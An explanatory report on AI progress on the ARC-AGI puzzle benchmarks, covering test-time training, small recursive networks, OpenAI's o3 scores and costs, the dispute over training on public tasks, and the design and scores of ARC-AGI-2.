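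A language model writes a grid one cell at a time and gives each possible colour a probability. Software usually takes the most likely colour or draws one at random. The ARChitects' program instead followed every option until the probability of the grid so far fell below a cut-off. Suppose the model gives red 55% and blue 45% for one cell, and gives a single colour 100% for each of the others. Always taking the most likely colour produces only the red version, but the ARChitects' program returns both.

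The cut-off keeps this manageable. If it is 20%, at most four complete grids can survive, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. At that cut-off, a 10 by 10 grid survives only if the model gives its cells an average probability of more than 98%.

The program then turned and recoloured the puzzle again and checked the probability the model gave each candidate answer in the new versions. Language models handle vertical bars badly when a grid is given as rows of text, but a quarter turn makes a vertical bar horizontal. A wrong answer that depends on the reading direction should therefore get a low probability in some of the new versions. So the method partly made up for the models' difficulty with shapes, as well as letting them adapt to a new rule.

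### How much the extra training adds

It's hard to say how much of the gain comes from test-time training and how much from the views, the voting and the earlier practice on other puzzles. Nguyen and Trinh ran one small comparison on the 4-billion-parameter model from NVARC, the 2025 winner. Test-time training raised its score from 2 to 6 on 30 artificial tasks, but only from 2 to 3 on 18 public evaluation inputs from ARC-AGI-2. These samples are too small to measure the effect reliably.

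Preparation matters too, since the vision network of Hu and colleagues did only about half as well without practice on the public training tasks. Differences in preparation make systems difficult to compare. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) points out that an untrained network given hundreds of variants of a task faces a different problem from an already trained network given a dozen. It adds that researchers often examine how much training a network gets beforehand, but pay much less attention to how much it gets on each test puzzle.

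### NVARC and the supply of practice puzzles

NVARC won the 2025 contest with 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, mainly by training the ARChitects' design on far more data. According to Nguyen and Trinh, its developers trained a version of Qwen3, an open language model from Alibaba, on 3.26 million samples from about 104,500 puzzles. About 90% of those puzzles were artificial, many of them written by language models. They also cut the model's vocabulary to 16 symbols, enough for the ten colours and some markers, so it could no longer write ordinary text.

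For each test puzzle, NVARC trains a new adapter on 128 altered copies of the demonstrations (eight orientations times 16 colour schemes). It searches for answers from 16 views, with a cut-off of 20%, and rechecks each candidate from eight more. An answer gains a point each time the search finds it and loses points if the model gives it a low probability on rechecking. This takes 9 to 23 minutes per puzzle on one graphics processor, and the 2025 and 2026 contests allowed an average of 12 (four processors for 12 hours, shared among 240 puzzles).

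The ARChitects themselves began that year by speeding up their old method and increasing the number of views for checking answers from 8 to 32. This scored 16.94% on the contest's live leaderboard in August 2025, but they decided it wouldn't be enough. They switched to a masked diffusion model, which starts from a grid of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, so it doesn't have to work from the top row to the bottom. It finished second with 16.53% on the private tasks. NVARC's larger supply of practice puzzles may have helped more than the new type of network, though the two entries differed in many other ways.

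More artificial puzzles don't always help. Nguyen and Trinh generated almost 96,000 tasks from 12,000 rules, with checks that the rules behaved differently from one another and that simple shortcuts couldn't solve the tasks. They then trained NVARC's model further on various mixtures and tested it on the semi-private set:

| Further training | Score |
|---|---|
| None (average of four runs) | 28.96% |
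| Real public tasks only (average) | 31.72% |
| Real public tasks only, with better use of the four processors (average of five runs) | 33.06% |
| Real public tasks plus the new artificial tasks | 28.61% |

Their artificial tasks looked quite different from the real ones. Every input had six colours, and 83.5% of the outputs were smaller than their inputs, compared with about 23% in the public evaluation set. Practice seems to help mostly when it resembles the test. The gain from public tasks also suggests that the hidden tasks have something in common with them, although every task is supposed to have its own rule. But the gain was only about three points, and repeated runs of the same system typically vary by about two.

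### Writing a program or drawing the answer

Greenblatt's system used induction, which means stating the rule first, usually as a program, and then applying it to the test input. The ARChitects' system used transduction, which means going straight from the demonstrations to the test output without stating a rule. Li and colleagues (2024) had a language model write thousands of new puzzles based on a few hand-made ones. They trained one model of each kind on those puzzles and found that the two models solved different puzzles.

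Programs and networks suit different puzzles. A program with the right rule can count 17 shapes and draw a bar of that length perfectly, while a network drawing cell by cell can easily stop at 16. But a network may easily clean up a ragged shape, even though defining "ragged" precisely would take pages of code.

Mistakes are also easier to catch in a program, because it can be tested on the demonstrations and a bad one usually fails. A network that draws only the test output can't be checked this way, which is why transduction systems depend so heavily on voting. A program that passes may still be wrong, like the toy programs in an earlier section that happened to erase colour 9. But when Nguyen and Trinh had a reasoning model write a program after giving its direct answer, the programs that passed were usually right, which made them a good choice for the second attempt.

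Combining the two kinds of solver should therefore help, but the size of the benefit varies. Case and Danger scored 31.53% by adding their symbolic program to NVARC, which had an official score of 24.03%. The real gain may be under three points, not much more than the usual variation between runs, because Nguyen and Trinh's runs of NVARC alone averaged 28.96% on semi-private tasks.

### Networks that start from nothing

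NVARC and the ARChitects both started from language models already trained on an enormous amount of text. Several researchers built systems without such models.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is the most extreme case because it trains only on the puzzle it is solving (including the test input but not its answer). Like the symbolic program MADIL, it looks for the shortest description of the puzzle, but it has no list of operations to search through. Chollet and colleagues explain that it uses the training objective of a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a short code and rebuilds the data from it. The objective penalises both long codes and mistakes in the rebuilt grids. Small, repeated adjustments to the network take the place of a search. If the shortest code for the falling-cells puzzle amounts to "coloured cells fall", the network will draw the missing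 output by the same rule.

The network scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. It had never encountered any other puzzles, so it can't have memorised them. Its scores are therefore unusually clear evidence that a system can find some of the rules by working only on the puzzle at hand.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and its successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), do train on many puzzles, but not on text. TRM's designer, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, replaced HRM's two linked networks with one of 7 million parameters. TRM keeps the puzzle, its current answer and a set of working notes in memory. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats the cycle up to 16 times. Training corrects it after each revision, so it learns to improve a flawed answer as well as to produce a first one. TRM scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

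Later tests cast doubt on whether the repeated revision was responsible for these scores. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) retrained HRM, TRM and a similar model, URM, alongside an ordinary network that doesn't loop. The looping networks were much better at sudoku and mazes, but the ordinary network was competitive with them on ARC-AGI-1, and all of them did poorly on ARC-AGI-2.

Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* supports the same conclusion. His system is a small standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which he trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored 44% on the public evaluation set, level with TRM, and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. The training data included the evaluation puzzles' demonstrations but not their test answers, and each puzzle had its own label, a set of numbers that the network adjusted as it learned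 that puzzle's rule. This is test-time training on all the puzzles at once, and it probably explains more of these networks' success than the loop does.

Refining the design has raised scores a little. The version described in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1, a gain of 5.4 points over the original TRM, but it gained only half a point on ARC-AGI-2, where it reached 8.3%. The paper also reports that URM reached 53.8% and 16.0% with a single attempt, but with twice as many layers of the same kind and twice as much training.

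### The contest winners of 2026

In 2026 Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and three other teams passed 85%. In general terms, Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation.

Nguyen and Trinh tested three open models in 189 runs on the contest's hardware. Their results show in more detail what had changed since 2025. After a year of further tuning, NVARC's model reached 34.86% in its best run. Newer open models that reason at length before answering scored much higher.

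The first was Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. It initially scored 26.81%, largely because it ran out of time. The hardware could produce about 62,000 tokens per test input, enough for one long attempt but not two. The researchers capped the length of the reasoning, gave every puzzle a first attempt before giving any a second, and had the model write a program to check against the demonstrations. They also trained it on 1,036 of its own successful solutions. The score rose to 44.03%, mostly because the time was managed better. ARC Prize had measured 42.4% for the original model with no time limit.

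Their best result, 56.67%, came from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. This model has 125 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion for any one token, because it consists of many small subnetworks called experts. Memory was the bottleneck, so the researchers removed the experts that mattered least, cutting the number in each layer from 512 to 296. This and other savings left room for 3.6 times as much working text, so the model could reason about more puzzles at once.

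This was still about 30 points below the four leading teams, so better open models can't fully explain the winners' scores. But they probably account for a good part of the rise from 24.03%, since tuning the older model gained much less on the same machines.

### Was scale the constraint?

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC (2025) | 76,000 | 20% public | 4% |
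| TRM (2025) | 7 million | 45% public | 8% public |
| Network trained from scratch (2026) | 76 million | – | 35.69% leaderboard |
| NVARC (2025) | 4 billion | – | 24.03% private |
| The ARChitects (2024) | 8 billion | 53.5% private | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | 27 billion | – | 44.03% semi-private |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (2026) | 125 billion before cuts | – | 56.67% semi-private |

Network size clearly did not limit scores on ARC-AGI-1. TRM, a network small enough to run on a phone, solved 45% of the public evaluation tasks, five times as many as GPT-4o solved when answering directly. The comparison favours TRM somewhat, because TRM can only do these puzzles, while GPT-4o's parameters also have to hold its knowledge of languages, history and other subjects. But specialisation could not have produced that score if a larger network had been essential.

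On ARC-AGI-2, however, most of the very small networks stayed below 10%, and the best results came from larger models that could reason at length. NVARC's small model beat many far larger ones, which is how NVIDIA presented its win, but it scored below Claude Opus 4.5, which reached 37.6% at about the same time. Yet the 76-million-parameter network that Faisal mentions scored higher than NVARC's model, which had about 50 times as many parameters, though the two were tested on different hidden tasks.

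Scale probably also mattered for Greenblatt's method, though less directly. Sampling works only if the model writes a nearly correct program at least once in a few thousand tries, which requires a model that is fairly good at both coding and guessing rules. Greenblatt credited his result to scale plus six days of work on prompts and software. Larger models may have been getting better at the puzzles for years without showing it when they had to answer directly. Running his system with GPT-3 and GPT-4 in place of GPT-4o would test this. If GPT-3 solved almost nothing even with 8,000 programs per task, then the growth of language models had been producing a useful ability all along that direct scores didn't show.

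## How did OpenAI's o3 reach human scores, and at what cost?

Greenblatt and the 2024 contest teams improved language models' scores by building software around them, while OpenAI trained the model itself to do much of that work. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced that a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. On the public evaluation tasks, it scored 82.8% at the lower computing level and 91.5% at the higher one. Both scores were above the average online worker's, which was about 60%, though the preview still failed some puzzles that people find easy. The higher-compute runs cost thousands of dollars per puzzle.

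### From o1 to o3

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, did much less well than o3. It scored 18% on the semi-private tasks in September 2024, compared with 5% for GPT-4o, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Its often-quoted score of 21% is for the public tasks, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a base model, did as well and took 0.3 minutes per task, compared with 4.2 for o1-preview. ARC Prize concluded that OpenAI had moved from memorising answers to memorising reasoning, and that the field still needed new ideas.

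Scores then rose quickly. Knoop's list, reproduced in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), gives 32% for the full o1 on its high setting and about 50% for o1 Pro, a more expensive version. So the rise from 5% to 76% came in four steps of 13 to 26 points.

The preview's lead over systems built outside OpenAI was also smaller than its lead over GPT-4o. Berman had reached 53.6% on the semi-private tasks, and ARC Prize reported that a large ensemble of contest entries that used little compute could score 81% on the private ones. In *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that the charts shown at the time left out rival results, including work from MIT that scored about halfway between o1 and o3.

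### How OpenAI trained the model

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) outlines how o1 was trained. The model attempted many problems, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to repeat the chains of reasoning that succeeded. It learned to break hard steps into easier ones, notice its mistakes and abandon an approach that wasn't working. OpenAI hasn't explained how it decides which chains to reward. ARC Prize guessed that the company checks answers automatically in maths and programming and relies on human labels elsewhere.

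For o3, OpenAI scaled up the same approach. Its *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports a further tenfold increase in both training compute and the amount of reasoning the model does when answering.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives some idea of what the additional training achieved. An earlier OpenAI system for programming contests had relied on human-designed procedures for generating and selecting answers. An early version of o3 did much better without them, with a contest rating of 2,724 compared with 2,214. When it couldn't easily verify a solution, it often wrote a slow but simple second program and compared the two programs' outputs. OpenAI's researchers hadn't designed this strategy. Greenblatt had needed separate software for that kind of checking.

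*o3 oh my*, a round-up of reactions to the announcement, quotes Kamradt's surprise that o3's prompt did little more than ask for the rule that turns the input grids into the output grids.

### Many attempts at the same puzzle

OpenAI also had the preview try each puzzle six times in the cheaper mode and 1,024 times in the expensive one. ARC Prize calls these attempts samples but doesn't explain how OpenAI chose among them. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Mitchell (2024) understood the method to be a vote in which the most common answer wins. Nathan Lambert, the researcher who wrote the Interconnects article, thought so too.

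Suppose the model finds the right grid in 30% of its attempts and never produces any particular wrong grid more than 10% of the time. With 1,024 attempts, the right grid is practically certain to be the most common answer. With six, there is a 42% chance that it appears only once or not at all. But if the model keeps making the same mistake, so that it tends to produce one wrong grid more often than the right one, extra attempts make that wrong grid more likely to be the most common answer.

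Voting therefore stops helping after some number of attempts. Stanford CS224R's *RL for LLMs reasoning* (2026), a set of lecture slides, puts that number below 100 for Minerva, an older Google model for maths. If o3 behaved similarly, most of its 1,024 attempts wasted money. But OpenAI may have had a better way than voting to choose among attempts. On a maths contest for school students, o1 scored 74% with one attempt and 83% with a vote among 64, but 93% when a separately trained scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts.

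### Did o3 search through reasoning programs?

In ARC Prize's announcement, Chollet speculated that o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning, perhaps the way DeepMind's AlphaZero searches through moves in chess. A system of this kind would write several possible next steps, have a second model score them, continue from the most promising one, and go back to an earlier branch if that one failed. Chollet thinks of each finished chain as a program written in ordinary language, so in his view o3 was doing a form of program synthesis.

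He saw a weakness in programs of this sort because a computer can't check them by running them on the demonstrations. Another model has to evaluate them instead, and it may do so badly when a puzzle is unlike anything in its training.

Lambert thought the cost could be explained without search. At o1's price of $60 per million tokens, a cost of about $5,000 per puzzle implied some 80 million tokens. That was far more than any model could write in a single answer, which had encouraged theories about search. But divided among 1,024 separate attempts, it was about 78,000 tokens each, a believable length for one chain of reasoning. ARC Prize's token counts gave a lower figure of about 55,000 per attempt.

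The cheaper mode fits Lambert's account well. It used 33.5 million tokens for 100 tasks with six attempts each, or about 55,800 per attempt. The expensive mode used almost exactly the same number per attempt, as you would expect if OpenAI simply ran the same process more times. The public tasks fit less well, with about 46,000 tokens per attempt in the cheaper mode and 23,000 in the expensive one, and ARC Prize doesn't explain the difference. Token counts also can't rule out a search within each attempt.

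*o3 oh my* quotes OpenAI's Nat McAleese, who gave a simpler explanation than Chollet did. He called o1 "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning and attributed o3 to scaling that training up. *o1 a technical primer* suggests that this could still amount to a kind of search, in which the model learns to try out and reject ideas within its chain of reasoning, without a separate search algorithm.

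So Chollet was probably wrong about o3's internal mechanism, but he may still be right that it puts together a new rule for each puzzle, which he thinks base models can't do. His claim that o3 proves "architecture is everything" is harder to defend, because the evidence suggests that o3 is a familiar kind of network trained in a new way.

### What one puzzle cost

OpenAI never sold the preview, so it had no price of its own. ARC Prize estimated the cost by borrowing the price of another OpenAI model, and has changed its choice twice. These are the figures for the semi-private tasks, with the cost per task worked out from the token counts at each of the three prices:

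| | Six samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens for all 100 tasks | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Tokens per task | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Time per task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Cost per task at $60 per million tokens (December 2024) | $20 | $3,420 |
| Cost per task at $600 (March 2025) | $201 | $34,200 |
| Cost per task at $80 (December 2025) | $27 | $4,560 |

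A token is usually about three-quarters of a word, so 57 million tokens is roughly 43 million words of reasoning about a single puzzle.

The first estimate used the price of o1. ARC Prize originally gave a cost of $6,677 for running the cheaper mode on the 400 public tasks, which works out at $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, which was ten times as high. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think*, reported the result as a rise from about $3,000 to about $30,000 per task. In December 2025 ARC Prize changed to the price of o3-pro, and the estimate fell back to $4,560. The amount of computing was the same all along. (One entry in ARC Prize's table seems to have missed the last update. It still puts the cheaper public run at $66,772, when 111 million tokens at $80 per million would cost $8,880.)

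These figures don't show what OpenAI spent, because ARC Prize's testing policy is to use retail prices, which can be well above or below a company's own costs. The public leaderboard had a limit of $10,000 for 500 tasks. The cheaper mode comes to $8,670 for all 500 at the first price, $86,700 at the second and $11,560 at the third, so it qualified in December 2024 only because ARC Prize used the first price.

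### The price of a few more points

At the $80 price, the cheaper mode cost $2,680 for the 100 semi-private tasks, or about $35 for each percentage point it scored. The expensive mode scored 11.8 points higher and cost $453,320 more, or about $38,400 for each additional point. Since a point equals one puzzle, each additional puzzle solved cost about a thousand times the cheaper mode's average.

Each doubling of the number of attempts added about 1.6 points, about half of what Greenblatt had gained per doubling, though he started from a much lower score and so had more easy puzzles left to solve. The preview's extra attempts solved almost half of the tasks that the cheaper mode had failed.

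ARC Prize estimated that paying a person would cost about $5 per task. By that estimate, o3's cheaper mode cost about five times as much as a person, and its expensive mode about 900 times as much. People may cost even less than $5, since at the rate LeGris and colleagues paid online workers, a solved evaluation task cost about $3.30 before bonuses.

### The dispute over training on public puzzles

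ARC Prize labelled the o3 preview "tuned" in its chart. OpenAI had disclosed that it trained the model on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of the 400 tasks, but gave no details. Rythm Garg of OpenAI later said that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of the training data and that the company had done no extra training on them at the end. Garg also denied that the team had been thinking about ARC when it trained o3.

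Marcus accepted that this was within the rules but objected to how OpenAI had presented the result. Someone watching the launch video could easily think that the model had come to the puzzles without practice, as a person does. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, added to the confusion by saying that the company hadn't targeted the test. Marcus also pointed out that nobody had tested the model without the ARC training. Chollet agreed that such a test would have been valuable, and ARC Prize acknowledged in its announcement that it didn't know how much of the score came from ARC data.

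The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated* argued that the o3 preview had trained on the puzzles and other general-purpose models hadn't, so their scores mean different things and shouldn't appear side by side without a warning. It also asked why OpenAI hadn't published a score for a version of o3 without that training, if that version did just as well. The author apologised for the word "cheated" but stood by the rest.

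The Foundation considered the training legitimate because the public training set exists for that purpose, and knowing its answers shouldn't be enough to solve the hidden tasks. The leading contest entries had also trained on ARC puzzles, often on far more of them. A commenter on the LessWrong post asked why people were complaining about o3 but hadn't complained about a previous champion trained only on ARC puzzles.

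Mitchell had liked the puzzles because a solver was supposed to need hardly any training on them, so she was disappointed that the 2024 contest winners had relied on so much of it. She raised the same concern about o3, asking whether it would have done as well without practicing on the public tasks. She also objected to the amount of computing it used.

Training on three hundred examples is unlikely to explain most of o3's 70-point lead over GPT-4o, given how much training the contest systems needed to reach lower scores. But it could easily have added some points, and the missing comparison was an obvious one to run. The six-sample mode would have been enough and would have cost a few thousand dollars.

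### The o3 that OpenAI released

The version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public on 16 April 2025 did much worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% on the semi-private tasks at the low setting and 53% at medium. The medium run returned answers for only 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. It scored 57% on the tasks it answered. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored below 3% at both settings.

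At the high setting, the model answered only 37 tasks, and the rest failed or timed out. It got 82% of those 37 right, but ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because the tasks the model finished first were mostly the easier ones.

The released model's "low" and "medium" settings control how much it reasons, whereas the preview's "low" mode meant six attempts per puzzle, each about 55,800 tokens long. A customer who chose "low" was therefore using a quite different system from the one that scored 75.7%.

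OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. It could also take images as input, and OpenAI had adjusted it for chat and other products. It had less computing power available for each answer than the preview, and OpenAI hadn't trained it directly on ARC tasks. With so many changes, the drop from 76% to 53% can't show how much the ARC training helped.

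The released o3 does show that a reasoning model could do fairly well without that training. It scored about ten times as high as GPT-4o and 21 points higher than o1 on its high setting. ARC Prize notes that o3 had probably still seen some of the public tasks, since they are widely available online.

### How fast the cost fell

Matching the preview soon became much cheaper:

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task |
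|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, six samples | 75.7% | $27 |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 72.8% | $0.67 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% | $0.02 |

Aigazine, the source of the GPT-5.1 figures, reports that the cost fell 300-fold in a year, from $200 for the cheaper o3 mode. That $200 is based on the old o1-pro price. At the price ARC Prize uses now, the cost fell about 40-fold, for a score three points lower.

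GPT-5.2 Pro is a better comparison for the expensive mode. ARC Prize calculated that it was about 390 times as efficient as the o3 preview had been a year earlier, according to a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. This figure is already based on an o3 cost of about $4,500, so it doesn't need the same correction.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also became cheap. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports Poetiq's claim that its system, built on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, scored over 40% for less than a cent per task. The released o3 scored about the same at its low setting. The best verified result for a cheap open model is much higher. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports a score of 89.0% at the model's maximum setting, which cost two cents per task, or about $2 for the whole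 semi-private set. The model still scored 84.0% at its low setting.

The yearly rate of decline depends mostly on the starting point. From the expensive o3 mode to the DeepSeek model, the cost fell by a factor of about 228,000 in just over 19 months, or roughly 2,000-fold per year. From the cheaper mode, it fell by a factor of about 1,340, or roughly 90-fold per year. (ARC Prize rounds the DeepSeek cost to the nearest cent, so the second rate could be anywhere from about 75 to 105.)

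The 90-fold rate is probably the better guide to how quickly the technology improved. Much of the larger fall comes from no longer running a model 1,024 times, which was a very wasteful way to gain 12 points. If anything, 90-fold is too low, because the DeepSeek model also scored 13 points higher than the cheaper mode. But some of the improvement may come from newer models having practiced more on this type of puzzle, which would lower their cost on ARC-AGI-1 more than on unfamiliar problems.

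The small differences between the top scores could be due to chance, since each comes from a single run on about 100 tasks, but the difference in cost is far too large to be chance. By July 2026, paying a person $5 to solve one of these puzzles cost about 250 times as much as having the DeepSeek model attempt it.

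## Why did scores collapse on the second version, and how did they recover?

In March 2025, three months after OpenAI announced o3, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2, and scores dropped almost to zero. The public version of o3 solved 53% of the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks at its medium setting but only about 3% of the new ones. The designers had thrown out tasks that suited machines and written new ones with more steps, and these changes probably caused most of the drop. Scores recovered in about a year. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% at $1.87 per task.

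### How the designers changed the test

Chollet and colleagues began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021, long before reasoning models existed, though they wrote some later tasks with those models' weaknesses in mind. They kept the format of coloured grids and demonstration pairs. The candidate tasks were unused puzzles held in reserve and new ones by the Foundation's staff and partners.

The second version left out every task that any team had solved in the 2020 contest, where teams mostly used brute-force search. Reviewers also compared the remaining tasks side by side to avoid keeping any two that a single program could probably solve.

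The designers split the evaluation tasks into public, semi-private and private sets of 120 each, using the human study to make the sets about equally hard for people, though not necessarily for machines. New tasks went mainly into the hidden sets, while tasks that were already public stayed public, so a model could have seen some of the public ones in training. When ARC Prize verifies an outside team's system, it therefore requires the public and semi-private scores to be within three points of each other, compared with ten for ARC-AGI-1.

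### The new demands, with an example of each

Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks have one main rule, such as "objects fall down", but many ARC-AGI-2 tasks have several that interact. In the public task 898e7135, the input contains some coloured objects and a rectangular frame with holes. The solver has to crop the grid to the frame, resize the objects to fit the holes, and put each one into the hole with the same shape. A solver that works out only one of these rules can't complete the task.

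In other tasks, the solver has to apply a rule repeatedly, and each result affects the next. In task cbebaa4b, the solver places objects one at a time, and the position and orientation of each depend on those already in place. This is especially hard for a base language model, which writes the answer from the top row down and so has to work out where every object goes before it starts writing.

Some rules also depend on context. In task b5ca7ac4, the solver separates out the shapes and stacks each one on the left or right of the grid, depending on the colour of its outline. According to Chollet and colleagues, AI systems of the time might find the stacking rule but had trouble with the colour condition.

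The last kind of task contains symbols that the solver has to interpret. Task e3721c99, for example, includes a legend of coloured rectangles with holes in them. The solver counts the holes in each of the other shapes and gives it the colour of the rectangle with the same number. On the test's website, Chollet and colleagues report that AI systems checked such objects for symmetry or mirroring but did not treat them as symbols.

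### The first scores

ARC Prize's analysis of April 2025 put the released o3 below 3% on ARC-AGI-2. The table that Chollet and colleagues give for 14 May lists it at 3.0%, level with the best of the other systems. All these scores are for the semi-private sets:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high setting | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| o3, medium setting | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| The ARChitects' 2024 contest system | 56.0% | 2.5% |
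| o4-mini, medium setting | 41.8% | 2.4% |
| icecuber | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| o1-pro, low setting | 23.3% | 0.9% |
| Claude 3.7, with limited reasoning | 21.2% | 0.9% |

A score of 3% is three or four puzzles out of 120. Chollet and colleagues regard scores below 5% as noise, so the order of the systems means very little. The sizes of the drops are more informative, because systems that had scored far apart on ARC-AGI-1 all scored near zero on the second version.

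### Why the scores fell

Removing the tasks that were open to brute force could have caused much of the drop by itself. Such tasks made up 49% of the private ARC-AGI-1 set. Suppose the share was the same on the semi-private set and o3 solved all of them. Its 53% would then include only four of the other 51 tasks, or 8%. This is an extreme case, since o3 surely missed some of the brute-force tasks and solved more than four of the others. But it shows that a score can collapse without any new kind of difficulty. Much of icecuber's drop followed from how the designers chose the tasks, because they removed those solved in the contest it had won.

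Scores may also have collapsed because the second version's tasks need longer chains of steps. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, finds that most ARC-AGI-1 tasks need only one or two steps. Even in that first version, success depended on the number of steps. Over 90% of systems could handle simple changes to a whole grid, but success rates were 40% to 60% for tasks about moving and reshaping objects, and below 10% for abstract rules with several steps.

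When a task takes several steps, the chances of getting each step right multiply. If each new task were like three old ones in a row, a system that solved 21% of the old tasks would solve about 1% of the new ones, as Claude 3.7 did. But o3 would still have solved about 15%, and it solved only 3%. A score that low would take a chain of five or six old tasks, so the length of the chain, at least in this simple form, doesn't explain all the drops equally well.

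People's results don't fit the simple form either. With two attempts, they averaged about 60% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and between 53% and 60% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The two studies tested different people, but a threefold chain would have cut 60% to 22%. Perhaps people check each step before taking the next, which keeps errors from building up. The released o3 could also check its work, but evidently not well enough.

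Grid size may have added to the problem. ARC-AGI-2 tasks generally have larger grids with more objects, and Bober-Irizar had already found that language models did much worse as grids grew. The puzzles were also less familiar. Chollet and colleagues admit that some ARC-AGI-1 tasks resembled patterns elsewhere, but they know of no precedent for any task in ARC-AGI-2.

CompressARC helps test both ideas because it doesn't read grids as lines of text and isn't trained on other puzzles. Its score still fell from 20% to 4%. That is a fivefold drop, compared with about eighteenfold for o3, so grid size and familiarity may have made the drop larger for language models. The comparison is rough because the scores are so low.

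The launch results can't be used to separate the causes any further, because the designers changed them all at once. A better test would be to make small-grid versions of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks and new one-step tasks on large grids, then give both sets to the same models.

### The recovery, with costs

In the table below, "verified" means that ARC Prize ran the system itself on the semi-private set. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize runs each commercial model once, without code execution or web search, and calculates the cost from retail prices. The last row is an official contest result on the private set. The remaining scores come from companies or from websites that collect them.

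| Date | System | Score | Cost per task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | About 3% | – | Verified, semi-private |
| September 2025 | Pang's program search | 26.0% | $3.97 | Verified, semi-private |
| September 2025 | Berman's evolved instructions | 29.4% | $30.40 | Verified, semi-private |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | Verified, semi-private |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | Verified, semi-private |
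| 5 December 2025 | Poetiq, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $31 | Verified, semi-private |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2, extra-high setting | 52.9% | $1.90 | Verified, semi-private |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | – | Reported by OpenAI |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.17% | – | Collected, hidden set |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | – | Collected, set not given |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | – | Collected, set not given |
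| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 83.3% | – | Collected, set not given |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.83% | – | Collected, set not given |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | $1.87 | Listed as self-reported |
| About June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, high setting | 72.08% | $2.74 | Verified, semi-private |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 61.4% | $0.04 | Verified, semi-private |
| December 2026 | Chen's contest entry | 91.25% | – | Official contest score, private |

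The September figures come from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists total costs of $476 and $3,648 for the 120 tasks. The software company IntuitionLabs lists the GPT-5.2 Pro score, along with 17.6% for GPT-5.1, the model that GPT-5.2 replaced, so OpenAI's score tripled between the two releases.

Most of the collected scores for early 2026 come from AI Stats, a benchmark website that isn't always reliable. It lists GPT-4.5 at 80%, which can't be right for a model that scored 10.3% on ARC-AGI-1. The scores in the table are more believable. For example, 69.17% and 75.83% match whole numbers of tasks, 83 and 91 out of 120. The GPT-5.4 Pro score and the date and status of the GPT-5.5 result come from another collector, There's An AI For That.

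Other scores don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks. Claude Opus 4.8's 72.08% works out to 86.5 tasks, so ARC Prize seems to give partial credit when a system solves only some of a task's test inputs. Partial credit makes the scores slightly higher than an all-or-nothing rule would.

Progress was uneven. Opus 4.8 scored lower than Opus 4.7, although API timeouts kept ARC Prize from completing a run at Opus 4.8's maximum setting, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Opus 4.8 scored 62.22% at its low setting and 71.67% at medium, but the high setting added less than half a point. Luck also affects single runs. In ARC Prize's results, the DeepSeek model solved at least three public puzzles at its high setting that it failed at its maximum setting.

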